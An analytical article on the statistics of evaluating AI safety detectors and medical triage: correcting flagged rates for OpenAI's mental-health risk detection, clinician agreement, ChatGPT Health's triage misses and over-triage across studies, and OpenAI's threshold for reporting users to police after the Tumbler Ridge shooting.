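$$\pi=\frac{0.0015+0.999-1}{0.80+0.999-1}=0.06\%.$$

Out of every million users, the detector flags 1,500, of whom about 500 are at risk and 1,000 are not. It misses another 125 who are at risk. With 800 million users, the corrected estimate of the number at risk is about 500,000 instead of 1.2 million.

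Other assumptions give very different answers for the same flagged rate:

| Specificity | True rate at 50% recall | True rate at 80% recall | True rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.28% | 0.18% | 0.15% |
| 99.95% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Any of these specificities would be considered excellent in a test report, but the estimates range from zero to more than 2 million people. Specificity matters more than recall here because it applies to nearly every user.

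The flagged rate sets a minimum for the specificity. A detector that flags 0.07% of users for signs of psychosis can't have a specificity of 99.9%, because false alarms alone would then make up about 0.1% of users. The formula would give a negative rate, about −0.04%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) advises analysts to discard such impossible combinations. If 0.07% is the flagged rate, the specificity must be at least 99.93%, assuming the detector does better than chance.

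OpenAI has published neither the recall nor the specificity. It also hasn't said whether its 0.15% is the raw flagged rate or an estimate corrected for errors. The 0.06% therefore only illustrates how much the answer could change, and isn't a better estimate of how many users are at risk.

### Measuring the detector's errors

Before using the correction, an evaluator must measure recall and specificity on labelled cases, and a small error in specificity can greatly distort the result. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was measured on only 32 women without HIV.

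Estimating the true rate for ChatGPT would require far more labelled cases. Among 10,000 users who are not at risk, a detector with 99.9% specificity raises about 10 false alarms, but chance could make that anywhere from 4 to 16. With the assumed flagged rate and recall, the estimated true rate would range from below zero to 0.14%. Labelling 100,000 such users would narrow the range to 0.04% to 0.09%.

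Reviewers can save work by reading risky cases more often than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this each day for posts that break its rules. Posts with higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, and each then gets less weight in the estimate. In a simplified example, reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 riskiest users and 1,000 of the other 990,000. Each positive user in the first sample represents 10 users, and each in the second represents 990. If the reviewers find 50 positives in the first sample and none in the second, the estimated rate is 0.05%. A single positive in the second sample would raise it to about 0.15%.

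Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a flagged rate of 0.15%, that means any specificity below 99.985%. False positives also obscure changes in the true rate. In the example with 80% recall and 99.9% specificity, halving the true rate would lower the flagged rate by only a sixth, from 0.15% to 0.125%.

Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per message or per user. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a user sends 100 messages a week, then about 0.1% of harmless users will have at least one message flagged that week. A specificity of 99.999% for messages becomes 99.9% for users. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions, warns that the recall used in the correction must have the same unit as the flagged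 rate. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction couldn't recover them because it works only on what the detector flags.

Slingshot AI, a smaller company, has published the kind of counts that OpenAI has not. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work there, audited 20,000 randomly chosen sessions with its mental health chatbot, Ash. A language model searched the sessions for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed. In 77 of those 80, Ash had given crisis resources anyway.

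Among the 800 sessions, the classifier's recall was therefore at most 456/536, or 85%. It would be lower if some of the 456 were false alarms, but the clinicians didn't check for those. They also didn't review the other 19,200 sessions. If 0.5% of those contained risk that the classifier missed, the maximum recall would fall to 72%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rate of 0.38% is a lower bound, but it also has the wrong denominator. They divide the three sessions without crisis resources by all 800, including 264 in which clinicians found no risk. Dividing by the 536 possible positives gives 0.56%.

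### What the clinicians agreed about

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' responses to serious mental health situations. Compared with GPT-4o, the new GPT-5 model gave 39% fewer undesired responses in conversations about psychosis and other severe symptoms, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

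If each response has a right answer and clinicians make mistakes independently, their rate of agreement implies that each clinician is about 82% to 87% accurate. Shared mistakes could make their true accuracy much lower. Without assuming independence, the agreement rate gives only an upper limit of 86% to 89% on their average accuracy.

Raw agreement is also hard to interpret without the share of responses that clinicians called undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. Agreement of 71% to 77% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if that share was half, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if it was a fifth.

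Independent mistakes by the clinicians would make the new model's improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose undesired responses really fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, and each clinician was right 85% of the time. The clinicians would label 43% of the old model's responses and 22% of the new model's as undesired, a reduction of only 49%. But if the clinicians shared a preference for the new model's style, the measured improvement could be too large.

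The 71% to 77% agreement is about the quality of responses. Two clinicians can agree that a reply was kind and sensible but disagree about whether the user was suicidal, so these figures can't be used as the recall or specificity in the prevalence estimate. OpenAI has not published an agreement figure for the risk label. In the audit of Ash, clinicians agreed about whether a session contained suicide risk or self-harm in 332 of 343 sessions (97%).

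Simulated conversations offer some evidence about grading suicide risk, which is harder than noticing it. Bentley and colleagues, who work mostly at the mental health company Spring Health, had language models play users with no, low, high or immediate suicide risk. Clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended level in 71.6% of 208 ratings. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they rated the risk lower than intended. Either the clinicians missed signs or the models portrayed the risk poorly, and the study can't show which.

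*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews studies, mostly of models from 2024 or earlier, in which chatbots did reasonably well at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels. In one study, three chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. This narrows the gap between the scores of urgent and mild cases, making them harder to separate even with a well-chosen threshold.

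### A score of 91% on hard cases

In OpenAI's automated tests, the new GPT-5 model scored 91% for compliance with the company's desired behaviour on suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. On psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the score rose from 27% to 92%. Each test included more than 1,000 conversations, so random sampling error is only about 2 percentage points.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases its existing models were handling poorly, and that error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. The 91% therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users receive a bad answer. OpenAI had introduced such hard tests because models were already scoring near the maximum on the earlier ones.

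Choosing cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. If two equally good models each mishandle a different 1% of conversations, the first will score 0% and the second about 99% on a test made up entirely of the first model's failures. This may explain part of the rise on severe symptoms, where failures fell by 89% on the test but by an estimated 65% in real traffic. On suicide and self-harm, the two reductions are close, at 61% and 65%.

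Language models graded the responses, and they make mistakes too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to scores like these. OpenAI doesn't give its graders' error rates, but Bentley and colleagues found that four language models caught between 77% and 85% of the chatbot behaviour that clinicians considered potentially harmful. Suppose OpenAI's grader catches 80% of bad responses. If it never marks a good response as bad, the true compliance rate is 89% instead of 91%. If it marks 5% of good responses as bad, the true rate is 95%. The correction is fairly stable here, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1, as they do for a grader barely better than chance.

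The addendum's main measure is whether a response avoids content that OpenAI's policies forbid. A model can do this without noticing that the user is at risk, and it can notice the risk and still respond badly. In the simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, clinicians recorded a failure to recognise possible risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. But they recorded a failure to ask about suicidal thoughts or current safety in 144, and a failure to give a specific, valid round-the-clock crisis resource in 41.

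This independent test covers how chatbots respond, but not the separate system that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. The simulated users were also only partly realistic, with clinicians rating how they communicated at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Each conversation ended after at most 20 turns or 4,000 words.

### Risk that emerges over time

OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. In October, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in a test of long conversations it had chosen as likely to cause failures.

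A detector that reads one message at a time also misses evidence from earlier messages. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at risk, and an ambiguous request is 20 times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. The request alone raises the probability of risk to 2%. If the user earlier showed a sign of distress that is 30 times as likely in someone at risk, the two signs together raise it to 38%, provided they are independent given whether the user is at risk. The combined evidence might justify contacting a relative, though neither sign would on its own.

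To keep such evidence, OpenAI developed "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that can inform ChatGPT's answers in later conversations. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the gains in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
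|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't report the rates before or after. If the 50% means that safe responses became one and a half times as common, the earlier rate of safe responses was at most 67%, so at least a third of responses in the suicide and self-harm test had been unsafe. This test must then also differ from the one in October, because a score of 95% can't rise by half. If the 50% means that unsafe responses fell by half, the earlier rate could have been anything.

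The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. These averages cover only summaries the model wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have. An inaccurate summary could also cause problems for longer than one misread message, because ChatGPT may use it in later conversations. OpenAI tested for one side effect and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without summaries, but that test doesn't count false alarms.

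### Who receives a trusted-contact notice

The trusted-contact system filters cases in two stages, so its human reviewers, like the reasoning stage of Claude Code's classifier, can't catch cases that the first stage missed. In the earlier example of a million users, the detector flagged about 500 who were at risk and 1,000 who were not. If reviewers approved 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, precision would rise from 33% to 82%, while recall would fall from 80% to 72%.

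The total falls further because not every at-risk user has a contact. If 5% had one, the system would send a notice for 5% × 72%, or 3.6%, of the people at risk. All these rates are invented. OpenAI has not published how many notices it has sent, how many flags the reviewers rejected or how often the notices and rejections were correct. It could calculate the share rejected without new labels, since reviewers already judge every flag.

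When NPR (2026) asked about enrolment in September 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said adoption was good but gave no number. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature, and a colleague who created an account didn't see it either. When they asked the voice version about it, ChatGPT first suggested they were thinking of another app. The feature doesn't work in voice conversations, although OpenAI says it is working on that. NPR did not test how accurately the feature detected risk.

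Enrolment could also be lowest among the people who need it most. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up. These users may also write less openly about their thoughts. If so, recall measured only among enrolled users would overstate how well the system detects risk in everyone else.

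## ChatGPT Health and the sorting of medical emergencies

Whether to notify a trusted contact is a yes-or-no decision, but triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, uses several ordered levels. A system can therefore be wrong in either direction and by more than one level. Under-triage means giving a case a less urgent level than its reference label, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one.

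On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that answers health questions and suggests how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it two days later and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests or vital signs. Each of the 60 resulting vignettes (short case descriptions) had 16 variants, covering every combination of four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the vignette included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether it included an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once,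 giving 960 responses. Each time, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

### Four levels in one table

Half of the vignettes were clear cases with a single correct level. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement gives enough counts to rebuild most of the confusion matrix for the 480 responses to them. Where it gives only the direction of the errors, the table shows the possible values.

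| Reference label | Home | Doctor within weeks | Doctor within 24–48 hours | Emergency department | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent | 45 | most of 83 | rest of 83 | 0 | 128 |
| Semi-urgent | 8 | 119 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 128 |
| Urgent | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 123 | 35 | 160 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 33 | 31 | 64 |

ChatGPT Health's accuracy was 35% for non-urgent cases, 93% for semi-urgent ones, 77% for urgent ones and 48% for emergencies. Errors at the lowest and highest urgency levels can go only one way, so it over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases and under-triaged 52% of the emergencies.

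The overall accuracy of 66% does not show this pattern. Accuracy would have been 84% on a test with only the two middle levels. On the full test, it would have fallen only to 60% if ChatGPT Health had missed all 64 emergencies instead of 33.

The matrix yields a different two-by-two table for each threshold an evaluator might set for escalation. If escalation means the emergency department, recall is 48% and the false-positive rate is about 8%. If it means a doctor within 48 hours, recall is 99%, because only two responses fell below that threshold. If it means seeing a doctor at all, recall is at least 97%, but the false-positive rate is 65%. ChatGPT Health nearly always told people who needed a doctor to see one, but it often recommended going later than they should have.

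Treating every "within 24–48 hours" recommendation as an emergency would have caught the 33 missed emergencies and added at least 123 unnecessary emergency visits. That is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Emergencies are probably rarer in ordinary use than in this test, which would raise that threshold.

### How weighted kappa scores near misses

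Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement equally, so calling an emergency non-urgent is no worse than calling it urgent. Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to larger errors:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}.$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases with label $i$ and answer $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. Linear weights use the number of levels between label and answer, $|i-j|$, and quadratic weights use its square. If every error has a penalty of 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

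If every error in the matrix were off by one level, which is nearly true, ordinary kappa would be 0.54, linearly weighted kappa 0.68 and quadratically weighted kappa 0.81. A kappa of 0.81 counts as "almost perfect" on a widely used verbal scale, though the system missed half of the emergencies. Catching all 33 missed emergencies would raise quadratically weighted kappa only to 0.86.

The usual weights are also symmetrical, so telling someone with failing lungs to wait a day gets the same penalty as sending someone with a sore throat to a doctor. An evaluator can choose larger penalties for under-triage, but the result then depends on those penalties and is hard to compare with other studies.

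The same problem appears in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. Grok 4.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.84 but under-triaged 11 of 50 high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.92 and under-triaged four.

### Where the misses cluster

A referee of the Nature Medicine paper objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its answers. Only one of eight planned tests found a significant effect. The answer changed in 13.3% of borderline cases with a remark from friends or family, compared with 3.3% without one, and nearly all of the changed answers were still acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. When the diabetic emergency below came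 with test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of eight white patients and four of eight Black patients, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The 64 emergency responses come from only two scenarios. One is an asthma attack that continues after four uses of an inhaler. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies.

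| Scenario | Misses with test results | Misses with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

If the 64 responses in the first two rows were independent, the 95% interval around 52% would run from 40% to 63%. But responses to variants of one vignette tend to be right or wrong together, like the repeated attempts at one task that Gan and colleagues studied. The four miss rates imply a correlation of about 0.6, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent ones. This widens the interval to roughly 20% to 80%, which still understates the uncertainty because the two versions of a scenario describe the same patient.

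Including the textbook emergencies lowers the miss rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. They also ran the textbook cases more than two weeks later, possibly on a newer version. The contrast between scenarios is more informative. ChatGPT Health correctly classified emergencies with classic signs but often missed those where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. Its answers on asthma mentioned the raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

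The over-triage is just as concentrated. The supplement's counts by medical field show that ChatGPT Health told people to see a doctor in 31 of 32 responses about minor rectal bleeding, 20 of 32 about harmless palpitations, 19 of 32 about blood in the urine after exercise and 13 of 32 about a sore throat. Another 22 cases of over-triage came from one scenario, a facial paralysis that can look like a stroke.

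The study's results on suicide risk also come in blocks of 16 variants of the same vignette. One patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although normal blood tests have no bearing on the danger. Across seven such scenarios, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind, even though having a method indicates greater risk. It appeared in 23 of 96 responses for active suicidal thoughts without a method and 16 of 96 with one, but all the banners in each group came from a single scenario. This is good evidence that the banner is unreliable but weak evidence that it appears more often in less severe cases.

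### Who set the reference labels

Three physicians, all authors of the study, chose the labels independently. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) was 0.90. One of the three, Ramaswamy, had compiled the guidelines they consulted for each scenario. The 0.90 therefore shows that three colleagues applied the same guidelines consistently. Physicians who had not read those guidelines might have agreed less.

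The physicians could assign a vignette two adjacent levels if both seemed reasonable. They did so for exactly half of the vignettes. Ramaswamy told the referees that the even split was a coincidence. Either level counted as correct in these borderline cases, and 96% of the responses to them met that standard.

For 24 of the 30 borderline vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and internal bleeding, the acceptable answers were seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent answer 73% of the time. If all 24 had counted as emergencies, its overall miss rate would have been about 70% instead of 52%. Accepting either answer is fair to the system, but it means that failing to send someone to the emergency department counts as an error on only four vignettes.

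The two versions of a scenario also share one label, though they contain different information. When the sore throat scenario included a negative strep test, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home in all 16 variants. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16, often to get that test. Those 13 recommendations count as over-triage under the shared label, but they are a sensible response to missing information. Across all non-urgent cases, the over-triage rate was 34% with test results and 95% without them.

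### The dispute over the answer format

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) that these exam-like rules caused the failures. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own.

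Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-like prompt to 70.1% when the models answered ordinary patient messages in their own words. In one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to pick a letter and all 25 times when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, and two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

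The researchers then tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, and much of their first conclusion did not hold up. Rewriting the vignettes as patient messages and allowing free answers lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7%. Asking for a single-letter answer to the same messages raised it to 84.4%. The researchers withdrew the general claim that natural conversation fixes poor triage, and the title now includes the phrase "not only model capability". The next table shows how often the six models, each run twice, recommended the emergency department in the four emergency vignettes.

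| Vignette | Original prompt | Patient message, free answer | Patient message, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Miss rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

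Two language models were used to convert each free answer into one of the four levels, and some cells have two numbers because the results sometimes differed. All the misses in the middle column were answers scored as "within 24–48 hours". In many of these, the advice was to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home blood test was high. Across all 60 vignettes, the advice in 60% of the free answers depended on a condition of this kind, and 37% of the answers included a question for the patient.

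A conditional answer doesn't fit neatly into a confusion matrix, because it works as an escalation for someone who has a glucose meter and uses it but may be a miss for someone who doesn't. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose conversations with scripted patient replies, so that an evaluator can score the recommendation after the model has asked its questions, but neither side has run that test.

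Their evidence shows that a miss rate can vary between 17% and 50% depending on the format. They acknowledge that it doesn't show how much of the change is in the advice and how much is in the scoring, because the models wrote new answers for each format. A physician who reviewed 24 of the answers for them disagreed with the emergency label for the asthma patient, whose two vignettes account for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses. If that label is wrong, ChatGPT Health missed 5 of the remaining 32 emergencies, or 16%. One physician's opinion can't settle whether the label is right, but the headline miss rate depends heavily on it.

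The format can't be the whole explanation, though. With the original prompt and test results for ketoacidosis, the six models were right in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health missed 5 of 16. According to the researchers' log, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, which escalated least readily of the eight models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments. That may be part of the reason, although the model's threshold varied with the task.

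The 17% is also not directly comparable with the 52%. The six models received only the plain variant of each vignette, without remarks from friends or obstacles to care. ChatGPT Health missed one of those four plain variants. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, it recommended the emergency department in only 9, whereas ChatGPT Health did so in all 16. A frontier model can therefore fail on a case that the consumer product handles correctly, and testing only the plain variant can miss such failures.

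### OpenAI's reply and a later replication

OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It also said that it continually updates the model. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that people will use it for triage anyway, and that some of their questions will be about emergencies.

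The objection about typical use is fair, but it doesn't show that real use is safer. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their tidy vignettes an easy test, because real patients leave things out. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, cites a supporting study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but was much less accurate when real people supplied the information. Some gave incomplete details and others misread the answers. But a conversation also lets the model ask for missing details, so real use could be safer or less safe than the vignette results suggest.

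The closest replication is Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, which tested OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers, on the same 60 vignettes. OpenEvidence missed 12.5% of the emergencies. It missed none when it had test results and 25% when it had only symptoms, while ChatGPT Health did slightly worse with test results than without. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. The study shows that a system can do much better on these vignettes, but it relies on the same labels and the same two emergency scenarios.

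### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

A larger study, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern of errors. It used 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four urgency levels. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each vignette, the model received one long message with all the relevant facts and chose an urgency level.

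The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. They were right on 94% of emergencies but on only 20% of the cases that needed assessment within a week. Of their 786 errors, 763 were over-triage. ChatGPT Health had done best on the middle levels and worst at the ends, so its pattern isn't a general property of chatbots. The answer format made little difference here, since the chatbots caught 96% of emergencies when they gave their advice in a free sentence.

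The misses clustered again, this time by vignette and model. All 23 came from nine of the 28 emergency vignettes, and two older open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of them. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 made none. The vignette that chatbots missed most often described a person with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. As with ChatGPT Health and the asthma attack, the answers often described the danger but then discounted it because a classic sign, such as a suicide plan, was absent.

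Each chatbot also rated its confidence as low, medium or high. Of the 1,665 available ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. If an operator had sent every answer rated low or medium to a clinician, the clinician would have reviewed about 73 answers and caught none of the missed emergencies. To catch them with a rule based on stated confidence, the operator would have had to send every answer.

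The confidence percentages ChatGPT Health gave were hardly more useful, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Most of that gap came from differences between vignettes. Among responses to the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a correct answer.

The urgency levels contain more information than the confidence ratings. ChatGPT Health answered "within 24–48 hours" for all 23 missed emergencies, so treating that answer as an emergency would have caught every one. It would also have sent roughly 550 less urgent cases to emergency care, about 24 for each emergency caught. That is worthwhile only if a missed emergency is more than about 24 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency assessment.

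Moving the levels in the other direction reduces the over-triage. The chatbots ranked the cases in similar orders and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore fitted a rule for each chatbot that adjusts its levels, for example by changing one chatbot's "urgent" to "within a week". On newly written messages, the rules raised average accuracy from 51% to 68%, and none of the 13 chatbots still available caught fewer emergencies. However, the new messages described the same 112 cases, so the rules might work less well on new patients.

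Some of the over-triage also came from the labels. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes to fit a chosen urgency level, and one psychiatrist checked them. When 50 outside clinicians rated the cases, with five to eight ratings for each, pairs of clinicians agreed only 63% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.50. That is far below the 0.90 in the ChatGPT Health study, though psychiatric urgency may be harder to judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues treated a case as clear if at least 75% of its ratings agreed. On the clear cases, the chatbots' over-triage rate was 36% against the original labels and 23% against the clinicians' labels. Using the clinicians' labels also raised the miss rate for emergencies from 5.5% to 8.1%, because the clinicians classed some cases as emergencies that had originally been labeled one level lower.

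## OpenAI's rule for reporting users to the police

The triage studies could count missed emergencies because every vignette had a reference label. OpenAI has no such label when it decides whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police, because a positive case is a user who will attack someone unless somebody intervenes, and nobody knows that yet. Signs of self-harm lead to a crisis line or a trusted contact instead of the police. In the best-known decision of this kind, OpenAI did not call the police.

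### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, signed by one of its vice presidents (O'Leary, 2026). The letter says that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

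On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died of a self-inflicted wound. Reports agree on the total but describe two of the victims differently. The shooter's mother and a brother died at the family home. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* calls him a stepbrother, while Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) calls him a half-brother. Five pupils and an adult died at the school. AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026) calls the adult a teacher, but police described a teaching assistant. News outlets put the ban either seven or eight months before the shooting. Both are possible because OpenAI has given only the month of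 the ban.

The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which summarizes the same report, says that some of them urged it but the company's leaders decided against it. The local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms.

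After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary doesn't say what that account contained.

### A written criterion is a threshold

A rule in words works like a numerical cutoff because it determines how dangerous an account must look to reviewers before they refer it to the police. OpenAI's stated criterion was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. "Credible" sets a minimum likelihood of harm, and "imminent" limits how far off the harm may be.

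A user who will attack in eight months may not meet the second condition. OpenAI's reviewers could therefore have applied their rule correctly in June 2025, and the decision would still count as a miss if an evaluator defines a positive case as anyone who later attacks. Before counting errors, an evaluator has to choose between that definition, which tests whether the rule was any good, and defining a positive case as anyone who meets the rule's conditions, which tests whether staff followed it.

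The later rule still requires an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI now accepts evidence that is less explicit. O'Leary writes that the criteria became more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI stated the same rule in April in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

O'Leary doesn't say whether the earlier rule required all three details, but such a requirement could greatly reduce the number of attackers caught. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of attackers mention their target in a chat, 50% mention the means and 30% mention the timing. A rule that requires all three catches at most 30% of attackers, and only 9% if the three are independent. A rule that requires any one of them catches at least 60% of attackers, and 86% if they are independent, but it also flags many more harmless users, such as people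 writing thrillers.

Looser wording also leaves more to the individual reviewer. Two reviewers are probably more likely to disagree about whether a chat's author seems dangerous than about whether the chat mentions a date. The change could therefore have lowered the average threshold while making it vary more between reviewers. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any agreement figures for these reviewers. Kappa can't be calculated from the reported debate, because it was a group discussion of a single case. To calculate it, OpenAI would need pairs of reviewers to judge a few hundred flagged accounts separately before discussing them.

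OpenAI says that under its changed rule it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. This is plausible, because an account that divided the staff was probably close to the threshold, and a small change to the rule could have led to a referral. But whoever reached OpenAI's conclusion knew about the shooting, and outsiders can't check it. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that the company had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A better test would mix the account with others from the same month and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise it.

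O'Leary dates the change to "several months ago", which would put it before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and had received no answer when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. A lower threshold helps with accounts that OpenAI had already banned only if somebody judges them again, and the letter doesn't mention any such review. By March the company had been asked to review its earlier flags, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

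### Why one known miss can't set the threshold

Suppose a strict rule refers 50 accounts a year and a looser one refers 1,000. These numbers are also invented.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 50 | 1,000 |
| Attackers among them | 2 | 4 |
| Other users referred | 48 | 996 |
| Precision | 4% | 0.4% |

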